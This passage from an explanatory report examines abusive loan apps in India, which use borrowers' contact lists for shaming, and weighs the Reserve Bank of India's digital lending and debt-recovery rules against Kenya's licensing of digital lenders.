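The yearly rates exclude compounding and the "very high" interest that the Enforcement Directorate says lenders also charged. One borrower whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed had paid a local moneylender Rs 500 to borrow Rs 2,000 for a month, or 25%. Even the cheapest loan in the table, at 18% for two weeks, costs more per month. So the argument that digital loans rescue people from moneylenders doesn't hold for apps like these, at least on price.

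Refinancing through a related app makes the debt grow quickly. If each app keeps 25% of the loan, a borrower who needs Rs 5,000 to clear her first loan has to borrow Rs 6,667. A week later she needs a loan of Rs 8,889, and a week after that one of Rs 11,852. Four weeks after the first payout, she owes more than three times the Rs 3,750 she originally received.

If one operator owns all four apps, it has risked only that Rs 3,750, because each later payout came straight back to it. It would also record three loans as repaid in full. The apps in the Kudos case claimed to recover about 95% of their loans, and this kind of refinancing could inflate such a figure.

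### Contacts as collateral

A lender that is willing to shame borrowers can use their contact lists as a form of collateral. Like a pawnbroker holding gold, it then has less need to predict who will repay. One borrower told Ramesh and colleagues that people pledge papers for a home loan and gold for a gold loan, and that "digitally we have to pledge all our information". According to National Herald, a manager at a collections call center told an undercover team that everyone has at least one contact "who can utterly destroy their life".

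The threat to tell others about a loan works especially well on people who chose an app for its privacy, because they have much to lose if others find out. Several interviewees had avoided moneylenders and relatives because of gossip, and one liked the apps because "no one else will know".

A rough calculation shows how threats can replace credit scoring. It uses the Rs 5,000 loan with 25% withheld, and assumes that defaulters pay nothing and the operator has no other income or costs. The table compares the 59% default rate from Lu and colleagues' experiment, in which a Chinese lender approved everyone, with the 5% loss that the Indian apps' claimed recovery rate implies.

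| Default rate | Operator's average result per loan | Most that a perfect score could add per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | Loss of Rs 1,700 | Rs 2,213 |
| 5% | Gain of Rs 1,000 | Rs 188 |

Without threats, the operator badly needs to know who will repay. If threats bring defaults down to 5%, even a score that predicts repayment perfectly is worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth without them. The 59% probably overstates the losses, since some of the Chinese borrowers may have repaid part of what they owed. Indian borrowers could also behave differently. But the conclusion would hold even if the figure were much lower.

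Unlike gold, which a pawnbroker can sell to cover a loss, a contact list brings in money only if the borrower can find some. A frightened borrower with no savings has to get it from relatives or another lender, as Sinhaa did. The borrower then owes someone else, and the lender that threatened them records the loan as repaid.

A borrower who pledges gold gets it back when she repays, but she can't check whether a loan app's operator has deleted its copy of her contact list, so the operator can keep demanding money. The list also contains the details of other people, who never gave their consent. In September 2026, police near Hyderabad opened a case after callers allegedly used doctored images of a woman's young daughter to threaten her over a relative's loan, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Loan App Harassment Case Filed In Boduppal* (2026).

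### Whether the apps scored anyone

It is unknown how many of the abusive apps scored applicants at all. Newslaundry's article on the BBC documentary quotes a reporter who worked on it saying "Anyone can take a loan from these apps". This suggests that many did little screening, but the reporter was describing the investigation's findings and had not audited the software.

The figures in the Kudos case also fit the idea that collecting debts mattered more than choosing borrowers. The Enforcement Directorate puts total lending at Rs 22.2 billion (about $290 million) and profit at Rs 5.7 billion, or about 26% of the sum lent. An operator could hardly earn that much on tiny loans to strangers if most of them defaulted. Good scoring could also keep defaults low, but the scores in published tests are far too weak to cut a lender's default rate from 59% to 5% without rejecting most applicants.

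Some evidence suggests that the apps screened borrowers at least a little. Kudos's agreements made the app firms responsible for checking borrowers' eligibility, though the agency dismisses much of that paperwork as a front. Akanji and colleagues report that apps' privacy policies commonly give "creditworthiness assessment" as the reason for collecting contacts and messages. This may be true of all, some or none of the data. An operator that relies on shame would still want to check an applicant's identity and make sure that her contact list was real, because it could not threaten to shame her in front of people she didn't know.

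These operators' incentives strongly suggest that they needed little credit scoring, but there is little direct evidence so far. Investigators could settle much of the question from the servers they seize. If an app approved nearly everyone, or refused mainly people with few contacts, it was hardly scoring borrowers in the usual sense.

Licensed lenders operate differently from extortion apps. The Indian app lender that Agarwal and colleagues studied refused about a third of its applicants, and the apps that Ramesh and colleagues examined say they combine credit-bureau scores with phone data. Findings about how well phone data predicts repayment come from licensed lenders like these, so they do not show whether extortion apps used the data for that purpose.

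### Licensed firms behind the apps

Some finance companies rented out their licenses, which blurred the line between licensed and illegal lenders. One of them, Kudos, had Rs 100 million of its own funds, and 39 app firms lent more than 220 times that amount in its name. According to the Enforcement Directorate, the app firms supplied the money and set the fees on instructions from Chinese owners. Kudos had no app, did hardly any work and received about 4% of the profit.

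The Reserve Bank of India found the same arrangement at another finance company and canceled its registration because it had outsourced core decisions, including checks on borrowers and loan recovery, to the firm behind the KinCash and DoLoan apps. In a prosecution over a separate group of apps, the Enforcement Directorate accused three app firms, three registered finance companies and a payment company, The Hindu reported. A borrower could therefore have found the lender on the official register and still faced extortion.

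Firms that did their own lending were not always better behaved. An official told Money9 in 2021 that collection agents for some legal apps also shamed borrowers. Rediff's *Police Case Against Credit Firms After Man's Suicide In Latur* (2026) reports that in October 2026 police in Latur, Maharashtra, opened a case against officials of four credit firms, including a bank and a large finance company, after the death of a farm laborer who had allegedly been harassed over repayment. Blocking lenders' access to contact lists would not, by itself, end coercive collection.

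### Cases, deaths and removals

The best-known measure of the problem is a count of apps by a Reserve Bank working group. The group searched for terms such as "instant loan" and found more than 1,100 loan apps for Indian Android users across 81 app stores in January and February 2021. It judged more than 600 of them, over half, to be illegal, The Hindu reported. The count is a poor guide to the share of borrowers affected, because one operator can run dozens of apps and some apps may have had few users.

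The Reserve Bank of India's complaints portal received 2,562 complaints about digital lending apps between January 2020 and March 2021, according to Inc42's *RBI Spots 600 Illegal Lending Apps Out Of 1,100*. The bank's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* (2021) lists 133 complaints from September through November 2020 and 919 in December alone. The bank warned the public about unauthorized apps on December 23 and told people where to complain, so some of the increase reflects publicity.

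In September 2022 the cybersecurity expert Pravin Kalaiselvan told Newslaundry that at least 64 people had died by suicide in the previous year after threats from loan apps. An October 2023 BBC News report put the number at 60 or more. Most of the people in the BBC's count were in their 20s and 30s, and four were teenagers. Neither of these widely quoted figures is official, and the two probably overlap. Suicide usually has more than one cause, so some of these deaths might have happened without the harassment.

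The deaths have continued. Maloth's *Police constable dies by suicide* reports that a constable in Hyderabad who owed Rs 40,000 died in November 2026 after app operators allegedly threatened to send doctored nude images of him and his wife to relatives and neighbors.

By August 2024, the Enforcement Directorate had seized property worth Rs 3.5 billion and frozen about Rs 4.3 billion in bank accounts in a prosecution based on 43 police cases from the Hyderabad area. It arrested two Chinese nationals that November (Enforcement Directorate, 2024). Four more arrests followed in January 2025, in a case that began with 11 complaints in Kerala and Haryana (Enforcement Directorate, 2025).

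Ordinary police work has had less success. *Cyberabad Cracks Down on Loan App Frauds* (Desai, 2026) reports that police in Cyberabad, which covers part of greater Hyderabad, have registered 661 cases since 2022 over illegal loan apps and harassment by recovery agents. Yearly cases peaked at 246 in 2024, and police registered 55 in roughly the first half of 2026.

Cyberabad police arrested 24 people and filed 18 sets of charges. They list another 478 cases as disposed of and 165 as still under investigation. If each set of charges covers one case, these figures add up to exactly 661, and police closed 72% of the cases without charging anyone. Distance may be one reason, since police traced 45 of the accused to places outside the state.

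The government also targets the apps themselves. On August 19, 2026, the government's Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre gave Google three hours to remove Horizon Cash Service, Money Score Monitor and Zelicredit from its Play Store, and Google complied. According to Free Press Journal's *I4C Orders Google To Remove 3 Malicious Loan Apps Over Data Theft*, the agency accused the apps of overcharging borrowers and harvesting their contacts, photographs and identity details. The apps had attracted users through advertisements on Google Play. A notice on August 7 had named six other apps.

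Removing an app from an app store protects people who have not yet installed it, but the operator still has the contact lists it already collected. When Cyberabad police reported 115 links to Google around the start of the crackdown, Google removed 58 apps for breaking its policies, and developers had already taken down another 17 themselves. These figures do not show how many apps came back under new names.

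### What the counts miss

When a threat works, the borrower pays and tells nobody, hoping that the calls will stop, so the most effective collectors may generate the fewest complaints. National Herald reports that most victims are too ashamed to go to the police. Many of the borrowers whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed blamed themselves, and some were still grateful to the apps for helping when friends had refused. Borrowers who feel this way are unlikely to file a complaint.

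The 2,562 complaints made about all loan apps in India over 15 months may leave out many cases of abuse. If the average loan made under Kudos's license was Rs 5,000, app firms made about 4.4 million loans through that one company. Many of these would have been repeat loans, and most borrowers may have repaid without being abused, but the number of complaints is still tiny by comparison.

Some complaints bring no result. *Loan Recovery Harassment* (James, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Telangana High Court had to direct police to act on a complaint that a private lender's recovery agents had used "high handed measures". Relatives and colleagues who receive threats may not see themselves as victims of a lending crime, or may report an image they received without mentioning the loan.

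The counts also depend on where people report. The central bank's portal received 572 complaints from Maharashtra and only 185 from Telangana, although police in Telangana opened many of the best-known cases. About three-quarters of the victims in Cyberabad's cases were men. More men than women may borrow from these apps, or women threatened with sexual images may be less willing to go to the police.

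For the same reasons, the fall in Cyberabad's cases since 2024 is only weak evidence that abuse has declined, especially because reports there rarely lead to charges. A survey asking a random sample of borrowers and their relatives about threats over the past year would give a much better estimate of abuse than any of these counts.

### Shaming in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines

Lenders outside India have used the same method. PCIJ (2022), an investigative journalism center, reports that a 26-year-old government employee in the Philippines shut down her Facebook account and changed her phone number after a loan app texted her contacts about her debt. She had borrowed from as many as 20 apps. The app already had her relatives' numbers, so changing her own could do little to protect them.

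A study by Akanji and colleagues, which covers Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, reproduces a message telling a borrower's contacts that he was a criminal and had been "declared wanted". Kenya now bars lenders from using contacts to collect debts, and Nigeria bars loan apps from reading contact lists at all. Illegal apps in India had no lawful way to penalize borrowers, such as listing them with a credit bureau, which may help explain why some went as far as using doctored images.

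In all these countries, the pressure depends on the lender knowing who matters to the borrower, and a contact list is one way to find out. Akanji and colleagues point out that a call log can substitute for it, and it may be more useful to a collector because it shows whom the borrower has spoken to lately.

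## India's digital lending rules and their results

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) responded to loan-app abuse by writing rules for the banks and finance companies it supervises. The rules now cover every stage of a loan. Apps working for these lenders may no longer read a borrower's contacts or call log, and lenders are liable for what their agents do. There is little public evidence on how well lenders follow the rules. The rules also do not bind the unlicensed operators behind much of the extortion by loan apps.

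### The rules in order

The rules began with the working group that searched app stores for illegal loan apps in early 2021. In its report for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the group defined digital lending as everything from finding customers to recovering debts. RBI later adopted almost the same definition, so a firm that only collects debts for a digital lender has to follow the rules too.

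| Date | Step | Stage of the loan it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Working group report | None directly, but it led to the later rules |
| September 2, 2022 | Guidelines on Digital Lending | Data collection, loan terms, payment and complaints |
| June 8, 2023 | Limits on loss guarantees | Approval, by changing who loses money on bad loans |
| May 8, 2025 | Digital Lending Directions | All of the above, plus the choice between lenders |
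| July 1, 2025 (deadline) | Public list of loan apps | Before the borrower applies |
| August 6, 2026 | Recovery rules, in force from January 1, 2027 | Debt collection |

The *Reserve Bank of India (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025* replaced the 2022 and 2023 guidelines but kept most of their content. The law firm Kochhar & Co. concludes in *Digital Lending Directions, 2025* that RBI did not radically change its approach. The app list was one of two main additions.

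Since November 1, 2025, the Directions have also required lending service providers that work with several lenders to show the borrower every matching offer, with the lender's name, the APR, the monthly repayment and any penalties. A provider may rank the offers only by a measure it has published. It must also treat similar borrowers consistently and keep a record of how it matches them with lenders. A refused applicant learns which lenders did not match her request, but the Directions do not require anyone to tell her why.

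On November 28, 2025, RBI restated the 2025 Directions' rules for finance companies in its *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities) Directions, 2025* (2025), which is now the better place to look them up. RBI last updated that document on July 15, 2026. The provisions on data, payment and liability are nearly word for word the same, but the chapter on digital lending no longer lists revolving credit and credit cards among the loans that a loss guarantee may not cover. RBI may have moved that restriction to another set of rules.

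### Payment, price and responsibility

A lender must pay a digital loan directly into the borrower's bank account, and the borrower must repay directly into the lender's. No outside firm may hold the money or control its movement. Exceptions include loans for a specific purpose, which the lender can pay directly to a hospital or shop, and overdue loans, for which collectors can take cash if the lender credits it the same day.

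The payment rule is aimed at arrangements like the one at Kudos. Investigators can now check bank records against a simple standard. A finance company willing to rent out its license may also be willing to break the rule, but doing so would leave evidence.

Before the borrower commits, the lender must give her a key fact statement, a short summary that includes the APR. Under RBI's *Guidelines on Digital Lending* of 2022, lenders could not charge any fee missing from this statement. The lender must also pay the lending service provider's fees, so the provider cannot charge the borrower separately. An app that works for a licensed lender therefore breaks the rules if it keeps 25% of a loan without disclosing it.

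The Directions set no maximum price, so a lender may be able to charge a very high one as long as it does so openly. They rely on borrowers to read the terms and turn down bad offers, and the loan lessons in Malawi give reason to doubt that this works.

A borrower can also cancel a loan during a cooling-off period of at least one day by repaying the principal and the yearly rate in proportion to the time she had the money. On Rs 10,000 at 36% a year, one day costs about Rs 10. The lender may keep a "reasonable" processing fee if it disclosed the fee beforehand, but the Directions do not define "reasonable". With a Rs 300 fee, cancelling after one day would cost about Rs 310 in total.

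The cooling-off period protects borrowers less than the slower payouts that raised repayment in Mexico, where borrowers had time to reconsider before the money arrived. In India the borrower may already have spent the loan, for example on a hospital bill, and be unable to return it the next day.

Lenders also have to record each applicant's age, occupation and income, and may not raise a credit limit unless the borrower asks. The second requirement could slow the loan ladder, but it would have little effect if an app let borrowers make the request with a single tap on a notification. Unlike Indonesia's 30% rule, the Directions set no general limit on repayments as a share of income, although finance companies must follow a separate limit for microfinance loans.

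India requires lenders to report every digital loan to credit bureaus, however small or short. Other lenders can then see what an applicant already owes, which should make it harder to hide one app loan by taking another. Reporting also gives reliable borrowers a record they can show a bank. But missing a payment on a tiny loan can damage that record, as it did for millions of Kenyans.

If a provider mistreats a borrower, the lender is "fully responsible and liable". Both firms must name a complaints officer. A borrower can take her complaint to the RBI if the lender rejects it, gives an answer she does not accept, or fails to reply within 30 days. These rules help borrowers who know only the app's name, but they help much less when the app falsely claims to work with a licensed lender.

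### Loss guarantees

A lending service provider may promise to cover some of the lender's losses when borrowers default. RBI calls this a default loss guarantee. It appeals to lenders because the provider, which often finds and scores the borrowers, loses money if it chooses them badly. But a full guarantee is risky because it leaves the lender no reason to check the borrowers. The lender could simply collect a fee for the use of its license.

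The RBI therefore caps the guarantee at 5% of the money paid out from a fixed pool of loans. If a lender pays out Rs 100 million through an app and never recovers Rs 20 million, the guarantee provider covers Rs 5 million and the lender loses Rs 15 million. If only Rs 5 million is lost, the guarantee can cover all of it.

The provider has to back its promise with cash, a bank deposit or a bank guarantee. It can't add safer loans to the pool later to make the results look better. In an example from the RBI, a lender has lent Rs 200 million and has Rs 10 million of cover. After Rs 20 million of loans default, the lender claims the full Rs 10 million. Later recovering Rs 10 million from the defaulters does not restore the guarantee.

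Borrowers still owe their debts after the provider has paid the lender. The lender may share with the provider any money it later recovers, so a provider that also collects debts can have a direct interest in pressing those borrowers hard to repay.

The cap may also affect who gets a loan. In the earlier example of repeat lending, the default rates were 20% for new borrowers and 5% for repeat customers. At those rates, a 5% guarantee would cover all the losses on repeat customers but only a quarter of those on new borrowers. A cautious lender would then prefer people who have already borrowed, as Indonesian platforms did under a price cap. This is only an inference from the incentives, and Indian lenders could instead score new applicants more carefully.

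### What is left for scoring

Under the data rules, a lender may collect only what it needs, with the borrower's explicit consent. Even with consent, its apps may not access "file and media, contact list, call logs, telephony functions, etc." An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up a customer and check her identity. The borrower can withdraw consent and ask for her data to be deleted.

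These limits remove some useful information. In the Indian study by Agarwal and colleagues, call logs improved the simple regression. The models without call logs still used the number of contacts on the phone, which lenders can no longer access either.

Lenders can still use credit-bureau files, application details and, with consent, bank statements. The rules do not mention basic facts such as the phone's model, which proved useful in the Mexican credit-card study. Lenders must pay most loans into a bank account, so nearly every borrower can provide a bank statement, even if it shows little activity.

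*Between Lenders' Access to Phone Data and Digital Privacy*, an article by a technology lawyer in The Wire, argues that RBI's limits on lenders' access to phone data are too strict. It notes that fewer than 13% of Indians over 15 borrow from formal lenders, and that contacts and call logs can help lenders assess people without a credit history. It proposes letting lenders use phone data if the borrower consents, with a monthly limit on how often they read it and no access after the loan is repaid.

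Her proposal would let lenders use the data for debt collection as well as scoring. She sees value in an early warning, such as a text showing that a borrower's salary has stopped. But a lender could use it either to offer more time or to start pressing for payment before anyone else does. The case for access is stronger for scoring, where at least some evidence shows that the data help.

She also reports that lenders have got around the limits by using recent payments on bank statements to work out where borrowers are. A ban on one source of data does little if a collector can get similar information from another. Her argument here supports controls on how lenders use data as well as on what they collect.

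The rules also allow a lending service provider to store only basic details about a borrower, such as name, address and contact information. Building a credit score requires records of past borrowers and whether they repaid, so a provider would probably have to build it on the lender's own systems or with records that no longer identify anyone. This restriction protects borrowers from a provider that might sell or misuse their data, but it also makes it harder for a scoring firm to use data from several lenders at once.

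### Whether the rules cover text messages

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) does not mention text messages, which include revealing bank and payment alerts, in its 2025 data rules. It did not add them when it restated the rules for finance companies.

Interpretations of India's rules differ on whether lending apps may read text messages. Akanji and colleagues translated each country's rules into the permissions an Android app requests. For India, they listed files, contacts, call logs, telephone functions and biometric data as banned, but not text messages. They did list text messages as banned for Pakistan, whose rules name them. The lawyer in The Wire, by contrast, treats access to financial texts as something RBI would have to allow.

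The second reading seems safer for a lender. RBI's list begins with "like" and ends with "etc.", so its items are examples, and text messages are at least as private as call logs. The exception for sign-up and identity checks does not obviously cover months of old bank alerts. However, RBI named text messages in its 2026 rules on locking phones, so it could have named them here too. RBI could settle the question by adding them to the list.

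Even a rule that let lenders read only financial texts would be hard to enforce, because an Android app with permission to read messages can read all of them. The borrower would have to trust the lender to ignore the rest.

### Debt collection from 2027

In February 2026, RBI acknowledged that its detailed instructions on recovery agents covered only commercial banks and housing finance companies (RBI, 2026). Other finance companies, the kind of lender Kudos was, had only shorter rules. RBI published a revised draft in May and issued the final rules on August 6, with separate versions for nine classes of lender, including finance companies (RBI, 2026).

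RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Fourth Amendment Directions, 2026* is the version of the debt collection rules for commercial banks. From January 1, 2027, a bank's collectors may discuss a debt only with the borrower or a guarantor. They may call or visit only between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. unless the borrower asks for another time. They may not threaten or humiliate the borrower, post her details on social media, or harass her relatives, friends or coworkers.

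This ban applies however the collector found a relative's number, so it covers cases that the data rules miss, such as a contact the borrower gave as a reference or a name on a bank statement. Banks must also ensure that collectors' targets and bonuses do not encourage harsh methods, and their policies must include compensation for borrowers who lose money because of improper collection.

Banks must record recovery calls and keep the recordings for six months. Inspectors could listen to a random sample, which would be far better evidence of how collectors behave than complaints are. The recordings will not include threats that a collector sends from a private phone, and if a borrower waits more than six months to complain, the bank may have deleted the evidence.

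The same rules cover a newer collection method, in which lenders use software to lock a borrower's phone remotely. Respondents to the first draft had asked that lenders be allowed to use it, according to RBI (2026). RBI allowed it only where the loan paid for the device, so a lender may not lock a borrower's phone over an ordinary cash loan.

| Time since the missed payment | What the bank may do to a phone it financed |
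|---|---|
| Under 30 days | Send notices, but not restrict the phone |
| 30 to 60 days | Restrict some functions gradually, but not outgoing calls |
| Over 60 days | Apply all the restrictions in the loan agreement |
| At any time | Never block incoming calls, text messages or emergency features |

Once the borrower pays, the bank has an hour to lift the restrictions on her phone. If it misses that deadline or locks the phone wrongly, it owes her Rs 250 (a little under $3) an hour, up to the amount of the loan. Neither the bank nor the firm that runs the locking software may use the contacts, messages, photos or location history on the phone for any purpose.

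The bank is also not allowed to stop the borrower from doing her job, which could be difficult to apply. A delivery rider needs maps, mobile data and a work app, and these are most of the functions that would make her want the phone unlocked. If banks follow this rule, the lock may be a fairly weak threat against the borrowers who depend most on their phones.

A phone bought with a loan is at least real collateral that the borrower knowingly put at risk. A lender that can lock the phone has less reason to threaten her through people she knows. But most small digital loans do not finance phones, so lawful phone locking will not replace shaming where shaming was most common.

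### The public list of apps

The list lets a borrower check whether an app is run by or for the lender it names. Lenders had until June 15, 2025, to report their own apps and those of their providers, and the RBI promised to publish the list by July 1 (RBI, 2025). Each entry gives the app's owner, a link to the app and the contact details of a complaints officer.

Lenders supply the entries, and the website publishes them automatically without RBI checking them. A senior official at each lender certifies that the apps follow the rules. RBI forbids app firms to present a listing as registration or endorsement.

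The list is still easy to misread. The summary in TaxGuru's *Growing Menace of Illegal Loan Apps* (2026), which reproduces a March 2026 government reply to parliament, calls it a directory of "authorized" apps. A borrower who believes that might trust an app because it is listed, but a listing shows only that a supervised lender has claimed the app. The app firms that worked with Kudos could have legitimately appeared on such a list.

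The list is more useful for spotting impostors. If an app claims to represent a well-known finance company but that company has not listed it, the borrower has good reason to stop, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a delay in reporting a new app. She should also follow the link in the entry, because a fake app can copy a real one's name.

Researchers could now test whether lenders obey the data rules by downloading the listed apps and checking which ones request access to contacts or call logs. This would cost little, and RBI could repeat it every few months. Akanji and colleagues left India out of their study because they found no public registry when they collected apps in July 2025, the same month the list was due.

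### Results among regulated lenders

No such test has yet shown how many regulated lenders comply. In January 2026 a 22-year-old student told the Delhi High Court that several apps on the Google and Apple stores still read contacts and call logs and pushed users into giving consent. He said he had complained to RBI and received no reply (Srivastava, 2026, *Delhi High Court Seeks RBI's Response on PIL Alleging Data Breach*). He asked the court to make officials report how many platforms had broken the rules and what had happened to those platforms.

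These are a petitioner's claims, and the court had not ruled on them. But the Delhi High Court (2026) sought the same information, giving RBI six weeks to describe its enforcement of the rules, including what lenders had done about violations. It set the next hearing for April 1. In an earlier case, the court had told RBI and the government to make sure that lending platforms complied strictly (Bar and Bench, *Delhi High Court directs RBI, Central government to ensure digital lending platforms*).

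RBI has punished at least some serious breaches. It canceled the license of the finance company behind KinCash and DoLoan, a severe penalty that other lenders will have noticed. But a few such cases are weak evidence about routine compliance, because nobody outside RBI knows how many lenders it inspected or how many violations it found.

Complaint counts are also hard to interpret. RBI's portal had received 2,562 complaints by March 2021, before any of these rules. A later total would not be comparable because apps must now tell borrowers how to complain, so complaints could rise even if abuse fell. Allegations of harassment by licensed lenders have continued, as in the Latur case of October 2026.

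The effect on new borrowers is just as uncertain. The argument in The Wire that the data limits reduce access to credit is plausible, but it rests on research showing that phone data predict repayment. Showing that access fell would require comparing how many first-time borrowers lenders approved before and after September 2022.

That comparison would be hard to make fairly. Google restricted Indian loan apps in 2019, so some lenders lost data years before RBI acted. The cap on loss guarantees followed in 2023 and could also have made lenders more cautious. Better reporting to credit bureaus might make access appear to grow by adding existing borrowers to the records for the first time.

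A study could compare lenders that relied heavily on contacts and call logs before the rules took effect with similar lenders that did not. If the first group then approved far fewer people without a credit history, the data limits would be a likely cause. If that group's defaults rose among repeat customers as well as new ones, losing the ability to pressure borrowers might matter more than scoring them less accurately. RBI could require lenders to share the records needed for this study.

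An early assessment, the Center for Financial Inclusion's *It Is the Best of Times and the Worst of Times*, praised the limits for stopping lending apps from seeking excessive permissions, but cautioned that they could not fully replace a general data protection law. This still seems right as a judgment of the limits' design. The Delhi judges were asking whether the limits have stopped the apps in practice.

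### Illegal apps

Unlicensed operators do not report their apps, name a complaints officer or offer a cooling-off period, and they have no license for RBI to revoke. Other parts of government are responsible for stopping them. The technology ministry can order internet services to block an app, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre looks for illegal apps, and state police investigate the people behind them.

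The technology ministry had blocked 87 illegal loan apps by December 1, 2025, according to Telangana Today's *Government blocks 87 illegal loan lending apps under IT Act* (2025). Nearly five years earlier, the working group had found more than 600 in two months of searching. The two figures do not cover the same apps, and app stores removed many others, but 87 is a small number when operators can replace an app within days.

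NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports a much larger figure of 3,718 apps blocked by the government by June 30, 2026. That total includes fraudulent apps of every kind, not just loan apps.

The rules for licensed lenders can still hinder illegal ones. Google allows loan apps in its Indian store only if they belong to a regulated lender or one of its partners, according to a government reply in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). An illegal operator therefore has to find a finance company willing to vouch for it, fake a link to one, disguise the app as something else or distribute it outside the store.

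Some operators evidently manage this. The three apps in the Free Press Journal report were available on Google's store more than two years after that reply, until Google removed them on government orders in August 2026.

Police figures do not show that the 2022 guidelines brought a quick improvement either, since cases in Cyberabad did not peak until 2024. Stricter rules for licensed lenders could even have pushed cases up by sending some refused applicants to illegal apps, but nobody has measured how many.

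### The proposed law against unregulated lending

The working group wanted a separate law against illegal digital lending because the RBI could not deal with it alone. The government published a draft bill in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. The draft would ban anyone not registered under an existing law from lending to the public. Offenders would face two to seven years in prison, or three to ten if they used harassment or other unlawful means to recover a loan.

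The bill does not appear to have become law. More than a year after comments closed, the Finance Ministry still relied on the power to block apps under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and on investigations by the states, according to the March 2026 reply that TaxGuru reproduces.

The bill could help the police by making unregistered lending a clear offense. At present they may have to connect a threat to a particular caller, who can use a borrowed phone number and work for a call center in another state. Under the bill, they could build a case by proving that someone ran an unregistered lending business. They would still have to find that person, which the Cyberabad police have seldom managed. Longer prison terms will not deter operators who expect not to be caught, so the bill would probably achieve little unless investigators can also trace money and suspects across state and national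 borders.

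## Licensing, privacy enforcement and app-store rules in Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere

To curb abusive digital lenders, Kenya and Nigeria have relied on licensing or registration, fines for misusing personal data, and Google's rules on which loan apps its store will carry. Kenya's central bank has brought hundreds of lenders under supervision, and lending has kept growing. There is much less evidence on whether any of these measures made lenders treat borrowers better.

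### Kenya's licensing since 2022

A 2021 amendment gave the Central Bank of Kenya power to license and supervise digital lenders, and the bank's first rules followed in March 2022. Licensing began slowly. The bank had licensed 52 lenders by mid-2024 and 85 by some point in the first half of 2025, according to Sacco Review's *Kenya's banking sector shows resilience despite tight lending and rising credit risks*. Capital FM dates the figure of 85 to the end of 2023, which cannot be right if only 52 lenders had licenses six months later.

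Licensing then sped up, and the total reached 126 in June 2025. Radio Generation's *Central Bank licenses 42 more digital credit providers* reports that the bank added 27 lenders that September and another 42 in December. By October 1, 2026, the bank had licensed 281.

| Date | Licensed lenders | Their outstanding loans |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 126 | Sh76.8 billion |
| December 2025 | 195 | Sh110.1 billion |
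| May 2026 | 227 | Sh150.6 billion |
| August 2026 | 252 | Sh165.1 billion |

These totals cover only licensed lenders. When an existing lender gets a license, its old loans enter the figures, so the total can rise even if nobody borrows more. The central bank attributes the growth in 2025 mainly to the larger number of licensed lenders.

Established lenders probably account for some of the growth since then. The bank licensed 32 lenders between December 2025 and May 2026, while outstanding loans rose by about Sh40 billion. If the new lenders were as large as the average existing one, they would have added only about Sh18 billion, though one or two very large newcomers could have added more.

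This growth is evidence against the fear that licensing would sharply reduce lending. It provides little evidence about whether the extra credit was good for borrowers, since a licensed lender can still lend too much to people already in debt.

The Central Bank of Kenya had received more than 900 applications by October 2026 and had licensed fewer than a third of the applicants. It says many of the others still have to send in documents. Neither Capital FM nor Kipkemoi (2026), in *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders*, reports how many applications it refused. Without that number, it is unclear whether the long queue means the bank is keeping bad lenders out or simply that paperwork is slow.

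### Unlicensed lenders and complaints

The bank invites the public to report unlicensed lenders by email. The announcements that Capital FM and Kipkemoi describe include figures for licenses, applications and loans, but not for unlicensed lenders that the bank or police shut down. Growth in the number of licensed lenders doesn't show how many illegal ones are operating.

Borrowers may also find the official list hard to use. Entries in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), such as those for Abito Limited and Abepot Credit Limited, give the company's addresses, phone number, email and license date, but not the names of its apps. A borrower who knows a lender only by its app would first have to find out which company runs it. India's list links to each app.

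Predatory lending was still a political issue in Kenya four years after licensing began. In February 2026, Treasury minister John Mbadi answered questions about it in the Senate and cited the licensing regime as one of the government's reforms, according to Capital Business's *Treasury moves to tame predatory digital lenders* (2026).

Complaints do not show conclusively whether lenders improved. The lenders' association reports a large fall in complaints, but it credits its own code of conduct, which is separate from licensing. A better measure would be complaints per 10,000 customers at each lender, starting before it got its license. If complaints fell at newly licensed lenders but not at those still waiting for a license, licensing would be a likely cause.

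### The rules Kenya published in 2026

In a May 2026 statement, the central bank acknowledged that "many challenges" had limited the effect of the 2022 rules, including confusion about whom they covered. Parliament had replaced the word "digital" in the law with "non-deposit-taking" in 2024. In autumn 2026, the bank published new rules that match this wording and replace the 2022 rules.

The fullest official text is the draft that the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) published for comment in August 2025, and the details below describe that draft unless stated otherwise. The final rules differ from it on at least two points, the order in which lenders apply repayments and the fine for paying annual fees late.

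The draft covers lenders that do not take deposits, whether or not they work by phone. It also covers firms that offer asset finance, buy-now-pay-later and some peer-to-peer lending. It exempts banks, which leaves out M-Shwari and Fuliza. A Kenyan who borrows from both a loan app and through M-Pesa may have different protections for each debt.

In Kenya, a firm with more than Sh20 million in capital (about $154,000) needs a license. A smaller firm can register instead, with fewer documents and usually without the central bank checking whether its owners and managers are fit to run it. A registered firm must apply for a license once its capital, borrowings or loan book exceeds Sh20 million. At the average loan size in August 2026, a loan book that size is only about 1,160 loans.

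This could help honest small lenders, but an operator could try to split a large business into several small companies. The draft punishes firms that understate their capital. To catch splitting, the bank would also need to compare the companies' owners, payment accounts and apps.

| Stage of the loan | What the draft requires of the lender |
|---|---|
| Application | Take reasonable steps to check that the borrower can repay, and give reasons for any refusal immediately |
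| Data collection | Collect only what it reasonably needs to assess, pay out and collect the loan |
| Pricing | State the total cost and yearly rate, and get the central bank's approval before changing its pricing |
| Higher limits | Give 30 days' notice and get the customer's agreement |
| Early repayment | Charge no penalty and no interest for the remaining period |
| Debt collection | Do not threaten borrowers, shame them or message their phone contacts |
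| Complaints | Resolve them within 30 days and report on them to the central bank |

The duty to explain refusals goes further than India's rules. It could push lenders toward simpler scores, which are easier to explain. The effect will depend largely on whether the bank accepts a vague reason such as "low score".

Kenya's notice period for higher limits could make it harder for borrowers to rush through small loans to reach a large one, or to use a rising limit to cover the last loan's fee. At the Mexican lender that Burlando and colleagues studied, the median gap between loans was one day. A Kenyan customer could still borrow again that quickly, but she would have to wait until 30 days after the lender told her about a higher limit to use it.

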